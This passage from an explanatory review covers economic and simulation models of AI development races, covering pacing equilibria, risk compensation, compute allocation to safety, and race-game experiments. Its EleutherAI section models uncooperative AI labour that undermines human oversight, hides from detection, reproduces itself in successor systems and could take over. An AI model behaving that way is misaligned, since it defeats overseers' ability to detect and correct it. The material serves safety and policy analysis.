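exp(αA₁ − βA₂)

Each firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. The firms discount future profits at rate r. Development costs nothing in the model, so avoiding disaster is the only reason to slow down.

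### When joint pacing pays

Take the simplest case, where λ is constant whenever the frontier is above the threshold. Both firms start exactly on the threshold, with profits of 1 each. If both pace, their capabilities grow at speed g and their profits grow at rate g(α − β), with no danger. The present value of a growing stream of profits is its starting level divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate, so

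value of pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

If both race, their profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but a disaster could end them at any moment. This has the same effect on their value as adding λ to the discount rate:

value of racing = 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger, which means

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The left side is the danger racing adds, and the right side is the profit growth it adds. The discount rate cancels out.

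With g = 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the right side is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If we measure time in years, the two firms would both rather pace only if racing carried a chance of disaster above about 5% a year. With a hazard of 0.03, they would both prefer to race, even though the chance of disaster within ten years would be 26%. The firms count only their own lost profits, so the public might prefer pacing at a much lower hazard.

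### Three regions

Even if both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing, they may still race. Fudenberg and Koh look for Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's strategy depends only on current capabilities and the safety threshold, and is a best response to its rival's strategy from every possible position. They compare a racing strategy, in which a firm always goes at full speed, with a pacing strategy. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may race for a while but then pauses to let its rival and the safety threshold catch up. Once the firms are level and on the threshold, both move at speed g.

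The condition just derived gives the lower of two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β). Below it, no equilibrium has the firms pacing forever starting from a tie on the threshold. Either firm could race alone and earn at least as much as in a joint race, because it would face the same danger and a rival no stronger than before.

The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, is 0.15 with the numbers above and applies to a leader whose rival is sure to race. By pacing briefly, the leader avoids the hazard λ but gives up growth in its own profits at rate (1 − g)α. The rival advances just as fast either way, so β does not affect the comparison. If λ is above the cutoff, pacing briefly is worthwhile even against this rival, so constant racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium.

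The table shows one hazard from each region. The values assume a discount rate of 0.2.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | Which strategy is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 7.7 | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 0.10 | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.20 | 3.3 | 6.7 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.10, both firms prefer that both pace, but neither can make that happen alone. If each expects the other to pace, both pace and there is no danger, but if each expects the other to race, both race and the chance of disaster within ten years is 63%. The technology, the market and the firms' aims are the same in both cases. Fudenberg and Koh give an example from the middle region, using other parameters, in which a leader slows down while its rival races on. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 from racing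 immediately. That is only 1.5% less, but enough to make a profit-maximising firm race.

The middle region exists because each firm's progress harms the other. When both firms slow down, each suffers less of that harm, but a firm that slows down alone gets no such benefit. The region's width is (1 − g)β, or 0.10 in the example.

Outside the middle region, the parameters determine which of the two strategies is an equilibrium, while inside it the outcome depends on expectations and coordination. Suppose an analyst collected many industries like this one, all starting from a tie on the threshold and using one of these two strategies. External conditions would explain all of the differences in whether firms raced if every hazard were below 0.05 or above 0.15, but none of them if every hazard were between those values. The share of variance explained in the first case would therefore not help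 predict what an agreement could achieve in the second.

In the middle region, an agreement could move the firms from racing to pacing just by changing what they expect. In the racing region, the parameters would have to change, for example through faster safety progress. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.02 and 0.06, so an industry with a hazard of 0.03 would move into the middle region and one with a hazard of 0.10 would move into the pacing region.

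In this model, a more dangerous technology can make the industry safer. At a hazard of 0.03 the firms race and run a real risk, but at 0.20 they can pace and avoid it. A government that made racing slightly less dangerous, without making the safety threshold arrive sooner, could move firms out of the pacing region and make racing an equilibrium again.

The pacing region describes only what firms can sustain once they are near the threshold, so its name is slightly misleading. If safety starts far enough behind, the leader races forever under the pacing strategy itself, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and expose the firm to danger for too long.

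Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing is the only outcome in the racing region, even if firms can base their strategies on all past events, but the proof requires firms to discount the future heavily. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the discount rate and the hazard would have to sum to more than 1.3, which means a discount rate above 100% a year. For more patient firms, the model still rules out permanent joint pacing at low hazards, but the proof does not exclude temporary restraint.

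If the hazard grows as the frontier moves away from safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable. The discount rate then matters too, because patient firms give more weight to the high danger late in a race and so are more willing to pace.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds this structure in the case for racing and disputes it, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. Fudenberg and Koh's main model is not a prisoner's dilemma either. Below the lower cutoff, the firms would rather race together than pace together. Above it, they can sustain restraint because each sees the other's actions immediately.

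The dilemma can return if firms hide their progress. Developers have models that outsiders have not seen, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. A rival can observe the capability only after the lag, which is also when it starts to produce profits and danger. A firm that breaks away from joint pacing therefore builds a lead before its rival can respond. A longer lag increases that lead and makes breaking away more tempting.

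Their formula gives a maximum lag for each hazard in the middle region. With the parameters above, joint pacing can survive a lag of up to about four years at a hazard of 0.10, but only about eight months at 0.06, which is closer to the lower cutoff. If the lag is longer, both firms would still be better off pacing, but each would gain by secretly racing. Above the upper cutoff, pacing remains possible with any lag, though racing together is also an equilibrium. This version uses a weaker definition of equilibrium, and a firm that starts level with a racing rival cannot reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

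Firms can therefore benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest doing this by embedding evaluators from an outside body such as METR, which tests frontier models. Anthropic has promised to admit such evaluators, but in this model joint pacing depends on each firm seeing the other's progress.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, while in this model it makes restraint easier. The difference comes from timing. If teams choose their safety level only once, knowing that a rival is close gives them a reason to lower it. If they can respond to each other's choices, the same knowledge lets each team punish a rival that abandons restraint, which makes abandoning it less attractive.

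### When safety work encourages riskier systems

Even a developer with no rivals might respond to better safety by building more dangerous systems, which can offset the improvement. Economists call this risk compensation, and the classic example is the claim that drivers of safer cars drive less carefully. The forum post *Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024) applies the idea to AI.

In his main model, people outside an AI lab first choose an amount of safety work, S. The lab then chooses C, which represents how capable its system is and how widely it deploys it. The probability of survival is

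e^(−C/S)

A catastrophe is worth 0 to the lab, and survival is worth k + C. The constant k is how much better the lab considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The lab therefore maximises e^(−C/S) × (k + C). Pushing C a little further multiplies the lab's reward by a factor that shrinks as C grows, while it always reduces the chance of survival in the same proportion. The two effects balance when 1/(k + C) = 1/S, so

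C = S − k

If S is less than k, the lab does best by choosing C = 0.

With k = 1 and S = 2, the lab chooses C = 1, and the probability of survival is e^(−1/2), or about 0.61. If outsiders double S to 4 and the lab keeps C at 1, that probability rises to about 0.78. But the lab does better by raising C to 3, which lowers the probability of survival to e^(−3/4), or about 0.47. The lab's expected value rises from 1.21 to 1.89, so it gains from the safety work even though that work made a catastrophe more likely.

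The order of moves matters here. Trammell also considers a version in which the lab settles its plans before outsiders add safety work, and in that version the work simply raises the chance of survival. In another version, the lab also does its own safety work and may do less of it when outsiders do more. He leaves that effect out of the main model to isolate the lab's choice of capability.

Safety work does reduce the risk if the lab has little room to increase C. Suppose the lab gains nothing from raising C above 3. With k = 1, it reaches this limit when S is 4. More safety work then raises survival from 0.47 to 0.69 at S = 8 and 0.83 at S = 16. Trammell thinks aviation followed a similar curve. Hardly anyone would fly if planes crashed as often as the first prototypes, so early safety improvements led to more crashes by making flying popular. Later improvements reduced crashes per flight,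 because flying more recklessly offers passengers very little.

Safety work also helps until the lab responds, which may take years. It helps more if it makes the system the lab already planned to deploy safer without doing as much for a more powerful system the lab was holding back. It can also help if the lab underestimates how much additional safety work reduces the risk. A legal limit on C would directly prevent the offsetting response.

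If the lab considers life without AI worse than a catastrophe, so that k is negative, survival also rises with S. But Trammell thinks a positive k is more plausible.

Evidence of risk compensation in other fields is mixed. Trammell notes that it seems especially strong in NASCAR racing, where going slightly faster can win a race, but that many studies elsewhere have found little or none. He expects that it usually offsets only part of the gain in safety. A commenter on his post objected that AI developers were not holding back much, so safety work could hardly make them less cautious. Trammell agreed that this was probably true at the time but thought it could change. The delays at Anthropic and OpenAI described earlier suggest that developers have begun to hold back more. This makes risk compensation more plausible than it was in 2024, though it doesn't show how large the effect is.

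Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium contains a harmless form of the same effect. Whenever safety advances, the firms use the whole advance to build more capable AI, but the risk stays at zero because the model has a sharp threshold below which nothing can go wrong. Trammell's model has no such threshold for systems with C above zero, so a lab that uses better safety to justify more capability always loses some of the added protection.

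### How well the assumptions fit

Fudenberg and Koh model two identical firms, but the AI industry has more than two, and they differ. If a third developer is close behind and never paces, the other two will soon face the same danger even if they pace, and with lower profits, so they would have little reason to do it even if they trusted each other completely. The forum essay *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* describes another effect of such differences. Cautious labs adopt more safety tests than reckless ones and release their models later, so research that produces more tests could slow the cautious labs more.

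The model also assumes that the firms agree about the danger. Suppose racing carries a hazard of 0.20 a year, but one firm believes it is 0.03. That firm will expect to gain by racing alone, so joint pacing will fail even though it would be best for both. Evidence that corrects the mistake could matter more than any agreement. A shared estimate of the risk would also help prevent what the same reader of Trammell's post feared, that the developer least worried about risk would press ahead while everyone else held back.

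The two firms in the model care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also considered losses to society. A company's convictions can therefore matter in this model by changing how much weight it gives to a disaster. But one careful firm can't guarantee the outcome if its rival cares only about profit and the hazard is in the racing region. Real managers also may not work out an equilibrium and follow it, which is one reason researchers have people play race games.

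In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety progresses at a speed that firms cannot change. In practice, developers do much of the safety research themselves, and Anthropic moved staff into it during its delay. If a pause lets firms speed up safety research, pacing is more attractive than the model implies. If safety researchers need the newest AI models to make progress, a pause could slow them down and make pacing less attractive. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let firms choose how much to spend on safety, so their model fits disputes about budgets better, while Fudenberg and Koh's fits disputes about pace.

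Finally, a disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model destroys both firms' profits, but many serious harms would not. If only half of all disasters would end their profits, the firms would count a total hazard of 0.08 a year as only 0.04. They would then race at a level of danger that would allow pacing if every disaster ruined them. A government could narrow this gap by making developers pay for more of the harm they cause. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential. The firm has to expect the penalty before it deploys, because nobody could collect damages after such a catastrophe.

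Nobody has measured the hazard or the effect of a rival's progress on profits well enough to place today's developers in one of the three regions. People who describe the race as unstoppable are therefore assuming a low hazard to profits, a careless rival, or hidden progress. They usually don't say which, and each calls for a different policy.

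## What simulations of AI development are sensitive to

Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs depend on a hazard that nobody has measured. Researchers can still assume a value for it, simulate AI development month by month, and see how much the outcome changes under other assumptions. Two simulations from 2026 do this. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power, or compute, between making its models stronger, making them safer and serving customers. The other simulation, by the research group EleutherAI, models how misbehaviour might spread once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors.

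### From compute to catastrophe

Gan follows one lab through a "takeoff period", which begins when an AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. A capability index, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period.

Compute doubles every six months, whatever the lab does. At full speed, the lab uses 50% of it for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. The takeoff period then lasts 18 months, during which compute grows eightfold.

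Capability rises faster when the lab has more research compute and when its models are better at helping with research. Quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. For the same compute, the models at the end of the 18 months make research ten times as fast as those at the start. Compute also grows eightfold over that period, so research becomes about 28 times as fast (√8 × 10). The lab takes 15 months to cover the first half of the index and three months to cover the second.

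Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which protects all later models. The stock grows by 0.086 × y a month, where y depends on s, the share of compute that goes to safety:

y = ½ + ½(s/s₀)^½

Here s₀ is the usual 5%, at which y equals 1. If the lab quadruples the share to 20%, the square root doubles and y rises to 1.5, so the lab learns 1.5 times as fast. With no compute for safety, it still learns at half the usual speed, for example by studying the models it has deployed. If it uses all its compute for safety, it learns 2.74 times as fast as usual.

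Catastrophe, which here means losing control of AI for good, has two sources in the model. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up with every month spent at that level. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, however long the advance takes. Safety knowledge reduces both:

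hazard per month = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of advance] × e^(−S)

The functions h and k set the state hazard and the step hazard at each level of capability. A year of safety research at the usual share adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies every later hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36.

Suppose crossing some stretch of the index carries a step hazard of 0.05 in total and a state hazard of 0.05 a month. A lab accumulates a hazard of 0.10 if it crosses in one month and 0.15 if it takes two. Slowing down therefore adds danger unless the extra time produces enough safety knowledge. A year of safety research beforehand would reduce the hazard of the slower lab's crossing to about 0.05, although running its existing model during that year would add some danger.

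### Judgements behind the numbers

Gan takes the main figures from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulation from a group that also publishes AI forecasts. According to Gan, a takeoff at full speed would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. That chance would be about 40% if the government capped each company's risk, as judged by outside assessors. There are three leading companies, and a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

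Gan uses the 40% figure to set how productive safety research is in the simulation. He represents the cap as a 12-month pause at the start, during which compute stays constant, and calculates how fast safety knowledge must accumulate for the pause to lower the risk from 75% to 40%. A cumulative hazard H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so the hazard has to fall from 1.386 to 0.511. Running the existing model during the pause contributes 0.018, so safety research has to reduce the hazard after the pause to 0.493, or 35.6% of 1.386. This requires each month of research to remove 8.3% of all later hazard.

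Nobody observed that rate, and Gan says of the scenario's figures, "They are not estimates." He fitted the model to a judgement that a safety regime would nearly halve the risk, so the large benefit of delay in this model is partly an input.

The results also depend on the formula for y. To double its speed of learning, the lab must raise the share of its compute that goes to safety ninefold, from the usual 5% to 45%. The formula also uses this share rather than the amount of safety compute, so a lab whose total compute has grown eightfold learns no faster at a 5% share than it did before. Both assumptions make extra time more useful relative to extra safety compute.

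### Slowing down, pausing and spending more

Gan compares six rules for a single lab, five of which delay some level of capability by up to 12 months. The table shows the resulting chance of catastrophe at the fitted productivity of safety research and at a quarter of that productivity. In each column, Gan sets the danger of the technology so that developing at full speed carries a 75% risk.

| Rule | Risk at fitted productivity | Risk at a quarter of it |
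|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 75% |
| Cut research to about 8% of compute and raise safety to 25% | 16% | 60% |
| Pause for 12 months and move research compute to safety | 20% | 54% |
| Pause for 12 months and give all compute to customers | 63% | 69% |
| Raise safety to 25% at customers' expense, with no delay | 46% | 68% |
| Do research only with older models | 68% | 87% |
| Cap the monthly hazard and slow down on reaching the cap | about 65% | over 99% |

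The rules that move compute into safety early lower the risk in both columns. A cap on monthly hazard can raise the total risk if safety research is weak, because the lab then spends many months with dangerous models, and the lower monthly hazard can add up to more over that longer time. Using older models for research has a similar problem because it slows the lab mostly near the end, when its models are most dangerous.

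How a lab complies with a cap can matter more than the cap itself. At the fitted productivity, a lab that goes at full speed until it reaches the cap has the 65% total risk shown in the table. Gan also describes a lab that spends its first year entirely on safety research and then follows the same full-speed path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so it can do the same research with an eighth of its compute and put the rest into safety. This lab stays within the same cap, and its total risk is 2%.

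Customers would get nothing from that lab for 30 months. Gan puts the loss at 13% of the value of five years of services. But in the model, the lab's compute keeps doubling even though it would also lose the revenue that helps pay for new chips.

Even this approach works only if safety research is productive enough. Without any safety knowledge, the final model has a state hazard about 57 times the cap, so safety research must halve it 5.8 times. At the fitted productivity, with all compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and all of them take at least 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months (18 at full speed plus the permitted delay of 12). If productivity is below 57% of the fitted value, no rule can both stay under the cap and meet the deadline. A year of safety research followed by the delayed path does both once productivity reaches 69%. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results don't show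 whether any rule can.

If safety research achieves nothing, the rule that cuts research to 8% of compute raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer at every level. But a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the lab later moves through the dangerous levels faster. This result assumes that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed. If a sudden burst of progress raises the hazard more than proportionally, the pause could increase the risk.

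The best time for a pause also depends on assumptions about safety research. With the fitted figures, pausing at the start is best. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learn becomes obsolete along the way, it is best to begin the pause in month 9. Even then, the risk is only slightly lower than with a pause at the start, at 27% instead of 30%.

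### The prize and the foreign rival

The lab in that paper does whatever the rule requires, but in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three labs choose their own research shares. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, while a catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three. When the labs race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% risk.

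The slow path requires an extreme cut in the research share. Because compute keeps growing, halving the share delays the end of the takeoff period only from 18 to 22.1 months. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, delaying it to 69 months would require cutting the share from 50% to about 0.06%. Compute would grow nearly 3,000-fold in the meantime. Investors seem unlikely to pay for that growth if the best models hardly improved, so the 4.1% is better read as the effect of near-total restraint than of a realistic agreement.

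Gan attributes the racing to three pressures. Labs prefer to have their rewards sooner, each counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates, and each wants the prize. When labs put 50% of their compute into research, another month of delay would remove 0.083 of cumulative hazard. Under the first two pressures alone, labs would accept another month of delay if it removed at least 0.0075, so the contest for the prize has to explain the rest of the racing. But Gan chose the strength of the contest to produce that 50% share. Any other reason for haste, such as managers' belief that the danger is exaggerated, would therefore look like an effect of the contest.

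The result also depends on how dangerous full speed is. If the risk at full speed is about 11.8%, the first two pressures are enough to explain a 50% research share without any contest. If the risk is lower, no strength of contest explains that share.

Gan then removes the pressures one at a time to measure how much each contributes to the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing the contest first closes over 90% of the gap. Averaging over both orders of removal, as the Shapley value does, puts the contest's share at 65%. If full speed carries a 25% risk, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when removed first and 44% on average, which implies 19% when removed second. These are shares of the gap between two simulated worlds, and they do not measure how much of the difference between real developers is due to competition.

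The common rule achieves much less when only one lab adopts it, because its rivals slow down only partly. Requiring every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety lowers the risk from a race from 75% to 53.6%. In the single-lab model, where the research share cannot change, the same requirement lowers the risk to 46%. The risk probably stays higher in a race because labs use some of the extra safety to go faster, as in Trammell's account of risk compensation.

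*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a country whose AI is six months behind the leader's. At first, this follower gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader and the rest from its own research. If the leader stops, this spread slows as the gap closes, and the follower needs 12 months to catch up. The cap on monthly hazard and the use of older models both lower the leader's own risk, but they raise the global risk if the follower keeps racing, because they let it catch up at a high capability.

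If both countries pause, compute keeps growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed development would reach the frontier. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74 after two years of pause. Each side must therefore spend more on checking the other, until the checks cost more than the agreement is worth. Cooperation can last until month 18.9 of the pause. Joint safety research alone would extend this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of the checks alone would extend it to month 31.8. Doubling the cost makes agreement impossible from the start. These results depend on assumptions about national payoffs and the 12 months in which the follower can respond, and Gan calls the calibration illustrative.

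### Cooperative and uncooperative AI labour

Gan sets the danger of each capability level directly. EleutherAI instead simulates one way danger could grow, in which misbehaving AI systems help build successors that also misbehave. The model divides AI labour, the work AI systems do to produce the next AI systems, into two pools. Cooperative labour supports human oversight, uncooperative labour undermines it, and each tends to produce successors that behave the same way.

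Four processes decide how the shares change:

- Leakage is the accidental production of uncooperative systems by people and cooperative AI, for example through flawed training. EleutherAI puts it at 6.2% of their work.
- Propagation is the ability of each pool to reproduce itself. The central assumption is that both pools do this equally well.
- Detection covers half of current misbehaviour. Coverage falls as systems become more complex and as uncooperative AI finds ways to hide.
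- Repair fixes known faults at a steady rate, which in the calibration means that about 28% of all current misbehaviour is both detected and fixed.

At the start, 5% of AI labour is uncooperative. This is double the rate of misbehaviour observed in company tests and monitoring, about 2.5%, on the assumption that detection misses half. Human work still counts for five times as much as AI work at this stage.

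In a rough calculation from the equations, there are 500 units of human labour for every 100 units of AI labour. People and cooperative AI together leak about 37 units of uncooperative work, and the 5 uncooperative units reproduce themselves, for a total of 42. Repair removes 28% of these, leaving about 30 units out of some 590, so the uncooperative share stays at 5%.

Once AI does nearly all the work, reproduction matters more than leakage. Suppose 25 of every 100 units are uncooperative. The other 75 leak about 5 more, bringing the uncooperative total to nearly 30. Uncooperative AI has become better at hiding, so repair now removes only about 19% of those units and leaves 24. Total production is about 96 units, since filters throw away some of the work they catch. The uncooperative share is again 25%, so it has reached a new balance.

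That 25% is EleutherAI's central result. EleutherAI counts anything above 10% as high risk, but acknowledges that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The model also works best while the uncooperative pool is small, because the model omits what a large pool might do, such as attack the cooperative one. The 25% is therefore more reliable as a sign that the system leaves the safe region than as a forecast of where it ends up.

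### What would keep the share below 10%

EleutherAI changes one parameter at a time from the central case. Any of these changes would bring the long-run share just under 10%:

- about half the leakage, or 3%
- uncooperative AI that propagates about 30% less well than cooperative AI
- about three times as much detection
- about six times as fast repair.

Halving the leakage cuts the final share by more than half, because a smaller pool also reproduces less and is less able to stay hidden. Raising the repair rate has a less than proportional effect, and even an extremely high rate leaves the share at about 8%, because nobody can repair a fault before finding it. Changing the starting share or the leakage from human work makes no difference in the long run, because human work becomes a tiny part of the total.

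The amount of safety work required depends heavily on leakage. EleutherAI compares its model with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which an AI company builds a system that turns against it, and models that system with a leakage rate of 90%. Keeping the uncooperative share to just over 10% would then take a 30-fold increase in both detection and repair. At a leakage rate of 6.2%, a threefold increase in detection alone is enough. EleutherAI concludes that the industry invests too little in safety and suggests roughly tripling that investment, but this estimate is reliable only if the leakage rate it uses is accurate.

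### External, chosen or mixed

Neither simulation labels its parameters as external forces or institutional choices, so the table sorts the main ones from a single developer's point of view. The parameters whose classification is debatable are also the ones that affect the results most.

| Model | External | Chosen | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan | Growth of compute; danger of each capability level; rivals' catch-up speed | Research and safety shares; timing of a pause | Productivity of safety research; strength of the contest for the prize |
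| EleutherAI | Loss of coverage as systems become more complex; natural ability of uncooperative AI to propagate | Investment in detection; repair rate | Leakage; balance between hiding and detection |

Whether leakage counts as an external force or a developer's choice can greatly affect the answer. EleutherAI treats it mainly as an uncertain fact about the world, because it counts most countermeasures under detection and repair. On that view, halving leakage, the smallest change that gets the central case below 10%, would be good luck, and developers who wanted to get there by their own efforts would have to triple detection or multiply repair by six. But leakage comes partly from oversights and poor understanding, which better training methods might reduce. If developers can halve leakage that way, getting below 10% through this smallest change is up to them.

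In the model, making misbehaviour naturally three times easier to detect has exactly the same effect as tripling the investment in detection, because both change the same parameters. Finding that the outcome is sensitive to detection therefore doesn't show whether nature or institutions are responsible.

Gan's race is ambiguous in a different way. The fall in risk from 75% to 4.1% comes entirely from a change in research shares, and each lab chooses its own share, so the whole fall counts as choice if we classify by the last decision before the harm. But every lab in the model wants to race as long as the incentives stay the same, so for a single lab the fall mostly reflects external conditions. For a government that can impose a common rule, the fall is a matter of choice.

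Productivity is partly an external force and partly a developer's choice, because it depends both on how hard the problem is and on who works on it and how. It also changes how much the other choices reduce risk. The rule that cuts research to 8% of compute and raises safety to 25% lowers the risk by 59 percentage points at the fitted productivity and by 15 points at a quarter of that productivity.

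### What the simulations hold fixed

EleutherAI ran its model many times with random values for seven parameters, and 35% of the runs stayed below the 10% line. EleutherAI kept the repair rate fixed, so repair explains none of the variance among those runs, although a sixfold increase in the rate rescues the central case. Uncooperative AI propagated between 15% worse and 35% better than cooperative AI in these runs. That range leaves more room to worsen the outcome than to improve it, and it excludes the 30% disadvantage that would rescue the central case.

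In Gan's work, whether capping the monthly hazard raises or lowers the risk can depend on what he holds fixed. Suppose safety research is half as productive as he assumed. If he adjusts the danger of the technology to keep the risk at full speed at 75%, the cap raises the risk by 6.6 percentage points. If he leaves the danger unchanged, the risk at full speed rises to 93.5% and the cap lowers it to 88.1%.

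EleutherAI's most important assumption may be that all observed misbehaviour can propagate itself. EleutherAI says this is not true today but expects it to become more true. If only a tenth of misbehaviour propagates, the uncooperative share settles at about 1.5%. Other assumptions understate the risk. For example, the model keeps leakage and propagation constant, and when EleutherAI lets them vary over time, the share of runs that stay below 10% falls from 35% to between 20% and 29%.

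Both models also omit some causes of risk. Neither treats criminals who misuse an obedient AI as a separate source of danger. EleutherAI's model includes no competing companies and no policy changes in response to visible misbehaviour. Gan assumes in his main results that the danger ends with the takeoff period. Running the models more often, or over wider ranges of inputs, cannot show how much these omissions matter.

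The two simulations differ most on the effect of pacing, again because of how they are set up. In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows with calendar time, so slower development leaves more time for it to build up before the dangerous models arrive. EleutherAI measures time by the growth of AI labour and assumes that detection, hiding and reproduction all speed up together, so fast and slow takeoffs lead to the same final share.

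But EleutherAI calculates the repair rate in its model from calendar time. Known kinds of misbehaviour halved about every four months across recent Anthropic models, and EleutherAI assumes that AI labour doubles every five. Misbehaviour therefore halves about 1.25 times for each doubling of AI labour (the published rate is 1.27). If AI labour doubled every two and a half months while repairs took as long as before, the rate would be half as high. EleutherAI finds that a rate below the central value leads to a complete takeover by uncooperative AI. The speed of AI development therefore makes no difference in the model only if repairs speed up too. That depends on how safety work responds to automation, which neither simulation can show.

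## Experiments on race behaviour and on safeguards

Gan and EleutherAI had to assume how developers behave and how well safety work succeeds. Experiments can test such assumptions by changing one condition and keeping the others the same. Race games show how people or language models respond to conditions they cannot control. The players compete to develop a technology, and researchers count how often they choose speed over safety. Other researchers have compared similarly capable AI models from different developers, which shows how much might depend on the developer.

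### Playing governments and AI companies

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise about a race to build AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Two teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. Every team chooses two policy actions and divides its research capacity among projects without knowing the others' choices. Teams can keep their actions secret. A facilitator then works out the consequences. If a team deploys the most advanced AI, the story's ending usually depends partly on a dice roll.

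*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. When research was public, the companies almost always began to race. They spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but often neglected it in their own research until the end. Several teams often completed the most advanced AI on the final turn. In quite a few games, the side that was about to lose attacked the leader. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, but they commonly broke the agreement in secret.

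In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team with the most advanced AI the option to delay deploying it. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns. This was probably not because players were unaware of the danger, because in at least 25 of the games most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

So many informed people raced when they played an AI company that the role may matter more than the person. But the rules gave them reasons to race that a real company might not have. Each team had conditions for winning, the session had to end, and nobody would suffer if the AI turned out to be unsafe. The designers also built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The study can't show whether the rules caused the racing, because all its games used much the same rules. Testing that would have required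 some games with different rules, such as a single company or a longer final stage. The delays at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 show that real companies sometimes hold a model back, although neither was deciding whether to deploy AI as powerful as the game's.

The evidence also comes from the memories of three facilitators, who helped design the game and write the paper. They had filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games. Each listed recurring themes separately, and then they grouped the themes in a session led by a fourth author. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators may have steered the stories.

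The facilitators came away more worried that a race could lead to war. They judged that good outcomes almost always required coordination between teams that had strong incentives to compete, and that teams had the best chance when they built trust early and agreed on treaties with strict verification. They don't think AI must follow a predetermined path. Their view resembles Zwetsloot and Dafoe's, in which actors can change much more through collective arrangements than they can alone.

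### A race between two people

A simpler game makes it possible to change one rule and count the results. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Unsafe development also paid more immediately:

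| Own choice | Payoff if the rival is safe | Payoff if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew when it would stop. The player who was further ahead won a prize of 100, and players who tied split it. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. Each pair played under only one cap.

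The cap changes the expected payoff from racing. In a race of nine rounds, the average the rules imply, two players who are always safe each earn 9 from the rounds and 50 from the prize, for a total of 59. Two players who are always unsafe can each expect about 61 under the 10% cap, 27 under the 60% cap and 7 under the 90% cap. Under the two higher caps, both players would be much better off if neither raced. But if one player is always safe, the other can win the whole prize with a single unsafe choice. Even under the 90% cap, that choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and the player who makes it can expect to earn about 99.

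In all, 340 people completed the experiment. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would choose unsafe development less often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap. They found no difference. They also used a separate gamble to measure each person's attitude to risk, but this attitude did not predict how often they chose unsafe development.

The 10% cap was added later. Unsafe choices were about a third of a standard deviation more common under it than under either higher cap. One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but in both the regression results and the discussion, a lower cap went with more unsafe choices.

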